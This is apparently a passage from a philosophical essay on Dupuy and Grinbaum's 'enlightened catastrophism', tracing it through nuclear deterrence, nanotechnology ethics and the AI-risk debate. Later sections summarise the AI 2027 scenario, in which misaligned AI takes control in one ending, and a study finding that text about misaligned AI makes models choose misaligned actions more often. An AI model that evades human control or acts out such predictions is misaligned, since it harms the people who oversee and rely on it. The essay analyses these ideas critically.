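Continually revising the forecast can make things worse for a time. In the strong case, forecasters who announce a 10% risk bring the actual risk down to 0.8%. If they then announce 0.8%, people relax and the risk climbs back to about 9%. These swings between alarm and complacency shrink very slowly.

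### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

In *The War That Must Not Occur*, Dupuy writes that nuclear war gave him a "template" for rational doomsaying. Nuclear states try to prevent an attack by threatening to retaliate. Dupuy (2021), in *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, gives two reasons to doubt that this works. After a nuclear strike on their country, a leader would gain nothing by starting an exchange that destroyed everyone, so the threat is hard to believe. Deterrence also normally relies on occasional failures, as when courts punish some criminals and this discourages others, but nuclear deterrence cannot be allowed to fail even once. Perfect deterrence thus resembles the perfect warning, because its success removes the evidence that the danger was real.

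Theorists of "existential deterrence" answer that nobody needs to make threats, because the existence of the weapons is frightening enough. The strategist Bernard Brodie thought deterrence worked well partly because people feared it might fail. Dupuy argues in his 2010 essay that the near misses of the Cold War helped prevent a war by keeping this fear alive. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, said instead that "we lucked out."

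McNamara's explanation is at least as plausible. According to Inference's *MAD Made World*, he believed humanity had come within inches of destruction twenty or thirty times. If each of thirty near misses had a 2% chance of leading to war, the chance of surviving them all would be about 55%, so humanity could have survived without any special effect of fear. Near misses also keep people careful only if they remember them. In 2016 William Perry, another former defence secretary, said the danger was greater than during the Cold War and that most people were "blissfully unaware" of it.

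The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker still for new technologies. Nuclear arsenals exist, and their owners know what the weapons do and who would retaliate. A society that develops a self-organising nanomachine faces no retaliation for doing so, and nobody knows what the resulting disaster would look like. Dupuy himself concludes in the 2021 article that deterrence is a moral abomination, even though its rationality can be "saved" in theory.

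### Could people use the method?

Forecasters may lose credibility if they repeatedly warn of disasters that never arrive. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their arsenals, and no such war came. Dupuy takes his reply from Hans Jonas, who wrote that it would be unjust to mock alarmists afterwards, because having been wrong "may have been their merit". Jonas is right that a prediction can fail because people heeded it. But no disaster follows a groundless warning either, so forecasters need evidence that the precautions made a difference. Police can point to plots they stopped, whereas a committee that warned of an unprecedented nanotechnology disaster may have no comparable evidence.

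A prophecy of doom may also paralyse the people it is supposed to mobilise. Dupuy makes this criticism himself in the 2020 essay, where he attacks the French "collapsologists", who predict the collapse of industrial civilisation. One of them, Yves Cochet, called collapse certain around 2030 and said that people could now change its course only marginally. Dupuy thinks such predictions discourage action just as complacent optimism does. Collapsologists also attribute to him the idea that people have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if they regard it as certain. He rejects this as absurd and says that people should regard the catastrophe as necessary, which he distinguishes from certain.

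Most people would probably find a necessary disaster at least as discouraging as a certain one. In 2010 Dupuy suggested people should believe in fate as they believe in a fiction. This would make the method easier to live with, but it brings back the problem of disbelief, since people who treat a catastrophe as a fiction don't really expect it to happen.

Dupuy says in the 2020 essay that a lone prophet's method works best when listeners don't realise that the prophet has allowed for their reactions. He prefers a democratic version, in which a group knowingly adopts a shared image of the future as a convention. Shores (2022), in *Diabolical Diagramming*, objects that companies profiting from fossil fuels have little reason to join such a convention, and that their power may discourage everyone else. A government can limit companies without their agreement, so the method may not need unanimity.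 It would still need enough support to win a political fight, and Dupuy concedes, in a line Shores quotes, that enlightened doomsaying "is not a blueprint for political action".

The French planners had a five-year timetable and a process of consultation. Dupuy and Grinbaum describe their method as a practice for everyone from a single scientist to "the whole of the informed society", but they don't say who would choose the images, how often those people would revise them or how they would settle disagreements. An agency could fill some of these gaps by publishing a dated forecast of the disaster each year, with the measures that would prevent it and the evidence that would lead the agency to withdraw the warning.

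A warning would be hard to withdraw under the method as Dupuy and Grinbaum describe it, because the weight of the catastrophe must never reach zero. Shores asks whether people would have to start a new loop each time one ended without a disaster. In *The War That Must Not Occur*, Dupuy writes of postponing catastrophe forever. Permanent vigilance makes sense for nuclear weapons, since people could rebuild them even after complete disarmament. It makes less sense for a material that toxicologists have shown to be harmless, because continued alarm would distract from remaining dangers.

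## What became of the proposal in nanotechnology ethics and in thinking about AI risk

Dupuy and Grinbaum soon offered their method for more than nanotechnology. In 2005 they published a companion paper in the French earth science journal *Comptes Rendus Géoscience*, titled *Living with uncertainty: from the precautionary principle to the methodology of ongoing normative assessment*. The title no longer mentions nanotechnology and presents the method as a successor to precaution in general.

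When Dupuy returned to nanotechnology in a 2007 essay, he gave the method only a sentence or two. He called it a form of prudence that deserves the name of ethics, unlike the risk management he found in nine out of ten writings on the subject. He borrowed Kant's example of two shopkeepers who both treat their customers honestly, one out of duty and the other for fear of losing business. An observer could not tell them apart, but only the first acts morally. On this view, a company that tests its nanomaterials because a scandal would ruin it is not yet thinking about ethics.

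The 2007 essay also contains a better argument for revising norms than the drunk driver story. New technologies change the values by which people judge them. A 2002 report for the US National Science Foundation forecast a "transformation of civilization" and suggested that entirely new ethical principles might come to govern brain implants and robots. Dupuy doubted that any Bayesian could assign probabilities to the moral systems of the future. A planner could still look for a decision that would be acceptable under most of several moral outlooks. But a society in which everyone has a brain implant will probably approve of brain implants, and that approval would be a poor reason for introducing them.

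### The Foresight Institute's response

The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology advice from philosopher & physicist surprisingly useful* praised the method. This was unexpected, because Foresight promotes nanotechnology and was co-founded by Eric Drexler, whose vision of self-replicating machines belongs to the programme that Dupuy and Grinbaum criticise. The Foresight writer admitted that she hadn't read the whole article. Sentences about projected time made her eyes glaze over, so she skipped to the conclusions, where she found "excellent advice" that closely matched what Foresight was already doing.

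She quoted both of the paper's formulas, the optimistic image that people should bring about and the catastrophic one they should block. She was bolder about timing than Dupuy and Grinbaum, who warn that nobody believes a prediction made too early. She wrote that Foresight accepted that risk because more conservative organisations would eventually reword its early statements.

One blog post is weak evidence, but it suggests that a sympathetic reader could take up the practical advice without the metaphysics. It also shows how easily an interested party can adopt the method. Foresight wanted nanotechnology to succeed and was willing to supply the desirable image of the future itself. The method gives the public no way to tell when to distrust the people who supply such images.

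### Does speculation about the future crowd out the present?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made an influential objection to this style of ethics in his 2007 article *If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics*. He argued that writers on nanoethics start with an "if" and then forget it. They might begin by saying that if implants vastly expand human memory, society will have to deal with the resulting inequality, and end by discussing the inequality as though the implants were on their way. He thought this wasted people's limited attention for ethics on futures that may never arrive.

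Dupuy removes the "if" deliberately, so the charge of careless reasoning does not apply to him, but the complaint about wasted attention does. An official who spends a year on self-organising nanomachines has a year less to work on the toxicity of nanoparticles already on sale, a subject that Dupuy and Grinbaum set aside.

Dupuy offered an answer to this complaint in his 2007 essay, although he did not write it as a reply to Nordmann. He argued that people dream of a science before they do it, and that the dreams change the human condition whether or not they come true. He therefore thought ethicists should study science fiction and hype as seriously as laboratory results. His main example was the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who described death as a problem to overcome. Even if Kurzweil's science is worthless, Dupuy argued, people who come to see death as a technical problem may lose older ways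 of making sense of it.

This answer is sound, but it justifies studying present harm, which is different from enlightened catastrophism. If a dream is already doing harm, researchers can study that harm by asking patients how they think about dying or investors why they funded a company, without treating a future catastrophe as fated.

Nordmann (2008) came close to the same position in *No Future for Nanotechnology?*, proposing, in a discussion of Dupuy's doctrine, to treat nanotechnology as a process of the present. Researchers were already experimenting with connections between brains and machines, and some people were cursing their bodies for having been born too early. Dupuy and Nordmann agree that visions of the future matter now, but disagree about whether to use them to frighten people into changing course.

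Nordmann also brings out a weak step in Dupuy's reasoning. Dupuy infers that nanotechnology will be catastrophic because its results are unpredictable, and he points out in support that mathematicians call an abrupt jump in a system's behaviour a "catastrophe". But a catastrophe in the mathematical sense need not be a disaster. Water can freeze suddenly without hurting anyone. Nordmann compares Dupuy with the philosopher George Khushf, who looked at the same self-organising forces and hoped for a technology that would work in alliance with nature. Unpredictability alone doesn't show which of them is right, so Dupuy needs separate evidence that the surprises are likely to be bad.

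Nordmann also reports an objection from Armin Grunwald, a German specialist in technology assessment, that a perfect forecast of a predetermined future would be useless because nobody could act on it. Nordmann credits Dupuy with facing this absurdity and trying to turn it into a motive for action. But Dupuy's position, as Nordmann reports it, leaves regulators with very little to do day to day, because Dupuy expects rescue only from a dramatic change of course, not from better sensors, strict legal oversight or preparedness exercises.

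### Anticipatory governance

David Guston and colleagues at Arizona State University gave regulators more to do with an approach called anticipatory governance, which aims to build a society's capacity to manage a new technology while it can still be managed. The approach involves exploring a range of plausible futures, involving the public early, and placing social scientists and ethicists alongside laboratory researchers so that their questions can influence the work. In 2008 the Arizona group and its partners brought together panels of ordinary citizens at six sites across the United States to discuss human enhancement through the same converging technologies that worried Dupuy and Grinbaum.

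Anticipatory governance and ongoing normative assessment are both continuing practices that rely on public deliberation and do not aim for precise prediction. But in anticipatory governance, Guston and colleagues prepare for several futures without treating any of them as fixed. Dupuy and Grinbaum would classify this as the scenario method and doubt that it could move anyone to act.

Dupuy and Grinbaum may be right about motivation, since a citizens' panel that considers four futures in a weekend could well go home without fearing any of them. But people can prepare for several dangers at once, as a hospital does when it rehearses for fires, epidemics and power cuts. Preparing for several is also safer when the forecasters are wrong, because a society organised around one catastrophe may not have been watching for the one that arrives. Anticipatory governance also specifies practical details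 that Dupuy and Grinbaum leave open, such as who takes part and where they meet.

### Documented links to thinking about AI

No AI safety research appears to build on the 2004 paper. Dupuy and Grinbaum have few documented connections to the debate on AI, and none brings the full doctrine of enlightened catastrophism into it.

Grinbaum's own work is the most direct connection. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) proposes that governments and laboratories treat research on powerful language models as "dual use research of concern". The category comes from biology, where it covers research that could reasonably lead to something people could directly misuse to threaten public health, the environment or national security. Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapt for AI the seven criteria that a US biosecurity board uses to identify such research.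 For example, a criterion about making vaccines less effective becomes one about outpacing the tools that detect machine-written text.

This approach is much more conventional than the one Grinbaum took with Dupuy. An assessor has to judge what a line of research could reasonably lead to, and Dupuy and Grinbaum denied in 2004 that anyone could do this for technologies designed to surprise their makers. Grinbaum and Adomaitis still worry about "unknown unknowns", the misuses that no existing test would catch. But like Hansson, they hold that the mere possibility of harm is too weak a reason to condemn a technology, since it applies even to a kitchen knife. They want evidence that the technology could do harm on a large scale.

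Grinbaum and Adomaitis's history of biology also includes an example of how norms are revised. Around 2012 scientists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. The outcry led to restrictions on publication that lasted a few months and a freeze on US federal funding that ended in 2017, when the government issued a new framework. Officials revised the rules after researchers had made the virus, and no shared image of a pandemic had stopped the work beforehand. Grinbaum and Adomaitis expect AI research to continue too, and they consider their proposal partly symbolic in value because it would make politicians more aware of the stakes. Raising this awareness is the closest they come to the earlier aim of making a danger credible.

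Dupuy's best-known appearance in the AI debate is a quotation in a 2023 column by the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, carried by the Taipei Times. Žižek interpreted the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems as the panic of an elite that could no longer steer its own inventions. He quoted Dupuy's claim that the engineer of tomorrow will be a sorcerer's apprentice "by choice", rather than through negligence or ignorance. Žižek used the idea of surprise by design but left out the fated catastrophe. The quotation comes from an article in the journal *Le Débat*, not from the *Techné* paper.

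Žižek (2022) does endorse the fated catastrophe in *From catastrophe to apocalypse… and back*. He advises people to accept disaster as their destiny, imagine themselves looking back from it, ask what they could have done to avoid it, and then do those things today. He takes an example from Dupuy, who recalled a pollster saying before the 1995 French presidential election that if Édouard Balladur won in May, one could say that the election had been decided before it took place. Balladur lost in the first round. The example shows that an outcome can seem inevitable afterwards, but that this is little help to anyone deciding beforehand. Žižek also discusses machines that connect directly to the brain in the same essay, but he applies Dupuy's method to the ecological crisis.

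There is one link to an organisation concerned with existential risk, the Lifeboat Foundation. Its *Professor Jean-Pierre Dupuy* lists him as a member of the foundation's advisory board and reproduces two paragraphs of the 2004 paper, on Feynman's lecture and the philosophical programme behind nanotechnology. Neither paragraph discusses how to prevent a catastrophe.

The other connections to AI risk are only resemblances, though some are striking. Dupuy and Grinbaum's picture of engineers who build a structure and then find out what it does fits modern AI better than it fitted nanomaterials. Developers train a large network on text and then test it to see what it has learned, rather than writing rules for how a language model should recognise a joke. Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that some of the resulting risks emerge from training without any designer intending them. The motive Dupuy and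 Grinbaum describe fits less well, because developers also spend heavily on making their models more predictable.

### Is *AI 2027* a prophecy?

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published with colleagues in April 2025. Introducing an interview with him that September, Rodriguez called it a "narrative forecast" of a plausible and rapid path to superintelligence, in which a race between the United States and China could end with misaligned AI taking over. Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe a disaster in detail and hope it will not happen, which makes them look like Dupuy's Noah.

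However, *AI 2027* has the branching future of occurring time. Its story follows a single line until the leading developer has to decide whether to slow down, then splits into two endings. In one, the race continues and humans lose control. In the other, the developer slows down and humans keep control. Kokotajlo and his colleagues offer an unusually vivid scenario rather than a prophecy in Dupuy and Grinbaum's sense, which would have to be a fixed point, still true after governments and AI companies had reacted to it.

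Some readers have still taken the scenario for a prophecy. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, groups it with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and describes both as asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. This description overstates the claim of the scenario, which has two endings, and overlooks the "if" in the book's title. Yudkowsky and Soares warn of what will happen if someone builds superintelligence, and their warning is conditional in the same way as those of the French traffic service. Dupuy considers conditional warnings too weak, but this one is about as alarming as a warning can be.

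El Louadi's reading raises a problem for anyone who tries to make a catastrophe credible. Details make a story easier to believe, but each one makes it less likely to come true. If a scenario depends on five steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is about 33%. Readers who treat the scenario as a prediction will feel deceived when a step fails, even if the danger it illustrates has not diminished.

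### When a warning becomes training data

Language models learn from text, and much of what has been written about AI predicts that it will deceive people or turn against them. A model that learns from these predictions might come to behave as they describe, and the predictions would then have helped to cause what they predicted.

Tice and colleagues tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying how much of the training text discussed AI behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions noticeably more often in test scenarios. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. The further training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them.

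The models in this experiment are small by current standards, and their choices in test scenarios may not match their behavior in real use. Even so, the result poses a difficulty for enlightened catastrophism, which assumes that the audience for a prophecy of doom will recoil from it. A model trained on the prophecy may instead imitate the behavior it describes, so the same text could make regulators more careful and the next generation of models more dangerous. The experiment gives more support to the other half of the method, since the documents about well-behaved AI had much the same effect that Dupuy and Grinbaum hoped a desirable image of the future would have.

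This loop needs no projected time, since people write the text before developers train a model on it. Researchers can also repeat the process with different texts and measure the model's reaction each time, so a developer can learn how a model responds before releasing it. Dupuy and Grinbaum's forecaster cannot run such tests on a society.

### Does talk of inevitability serve the people building AI?

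In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), O'Sullivan argued that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. When executives warn that their technology could end humanity, they present themselves as its indispensable guardians and make ordinary regulation seem trivial. O'Sullivan calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". The prediction helps to fulfil itself, because investors put in money when superintelligence seems near, researchers follow the money, and governments hold back for fear of handicapping their own companies. He argues that warehouse workers managed by algorithms and content moderators traumatised by their work get little attention as a result, a point that applies Nordmann's complaint about speculative ethics to AI.

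A study of AI commentary gives O'Sullivan some support. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) closely read 31 texts by prominent commentators, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release. Thirteen were by enthusiasts, ten were by people who expected disaster, and the rest were critical or mixed. Garibay-Petersen and her colleagues conclude that the commentary's assumptions about time leave less room for democratic decisions. The study covers only what commentators wrote, so it can't show that readers became more passive as a result.

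O'Sullivan criticizes claims that a technology is inevitable, whereas Dupuy presents a disaster as inevitable so that people will prevent it. An executive who says that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does is telling the public not to bother trying to stop it. If O'Sullivan is right that people who believe a technology is inevitable stop asking whether to build it, then Dupuy needs them to believe in the disaster without believing that the technology that causes it is inevitable. That distinction is hard to maintain in public debate.

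Competition makes it harder still. Dupuy observed in 2007 that for any country the main risk of nanotechnology was being left behind, and that this discredited critical discussion from the outset. Suppose a company believes that its own system would carry a 30% risk of disaster and its rival's a 40% risk, and that the rival is 90% likely to build one if the company holds back. Holding back then carries a 36% risk, so the company goes ahead. Now suppose a prophet convinces everyone that both systems are twice as dangerous. Going ahead now carries a 60% risk and holding back a 72% risk, so the company has an even stronger reason to build first. The rival can reason the same way, although neither would face any risk if both held back.

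In this example, fear slows nobody down until something restrains the rival. With the original risks, the company does better to hold back once the chance that its rival will build falls below 75%. An enforceable agreement could lower the chance that far. A frightening prophecy might help win support for such an agreement, but can't replace it.

O'Sullivan himself suggests institutional remedies of this kind: citizens' assemblies with real authority, international limits on the most dangerous research, and a precautionary rule requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they deploy it. Unlike the Barnier law that Dupuy and Grinbaum attacked, this rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, so officials do not have to work out what response is proportionate to an unknown damage. The developer would have to show that a system is safe even though its behaviour may surprise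 the people who trained it. The rule could amount to a ban or to a formality, depending on how much proof officials demanded.
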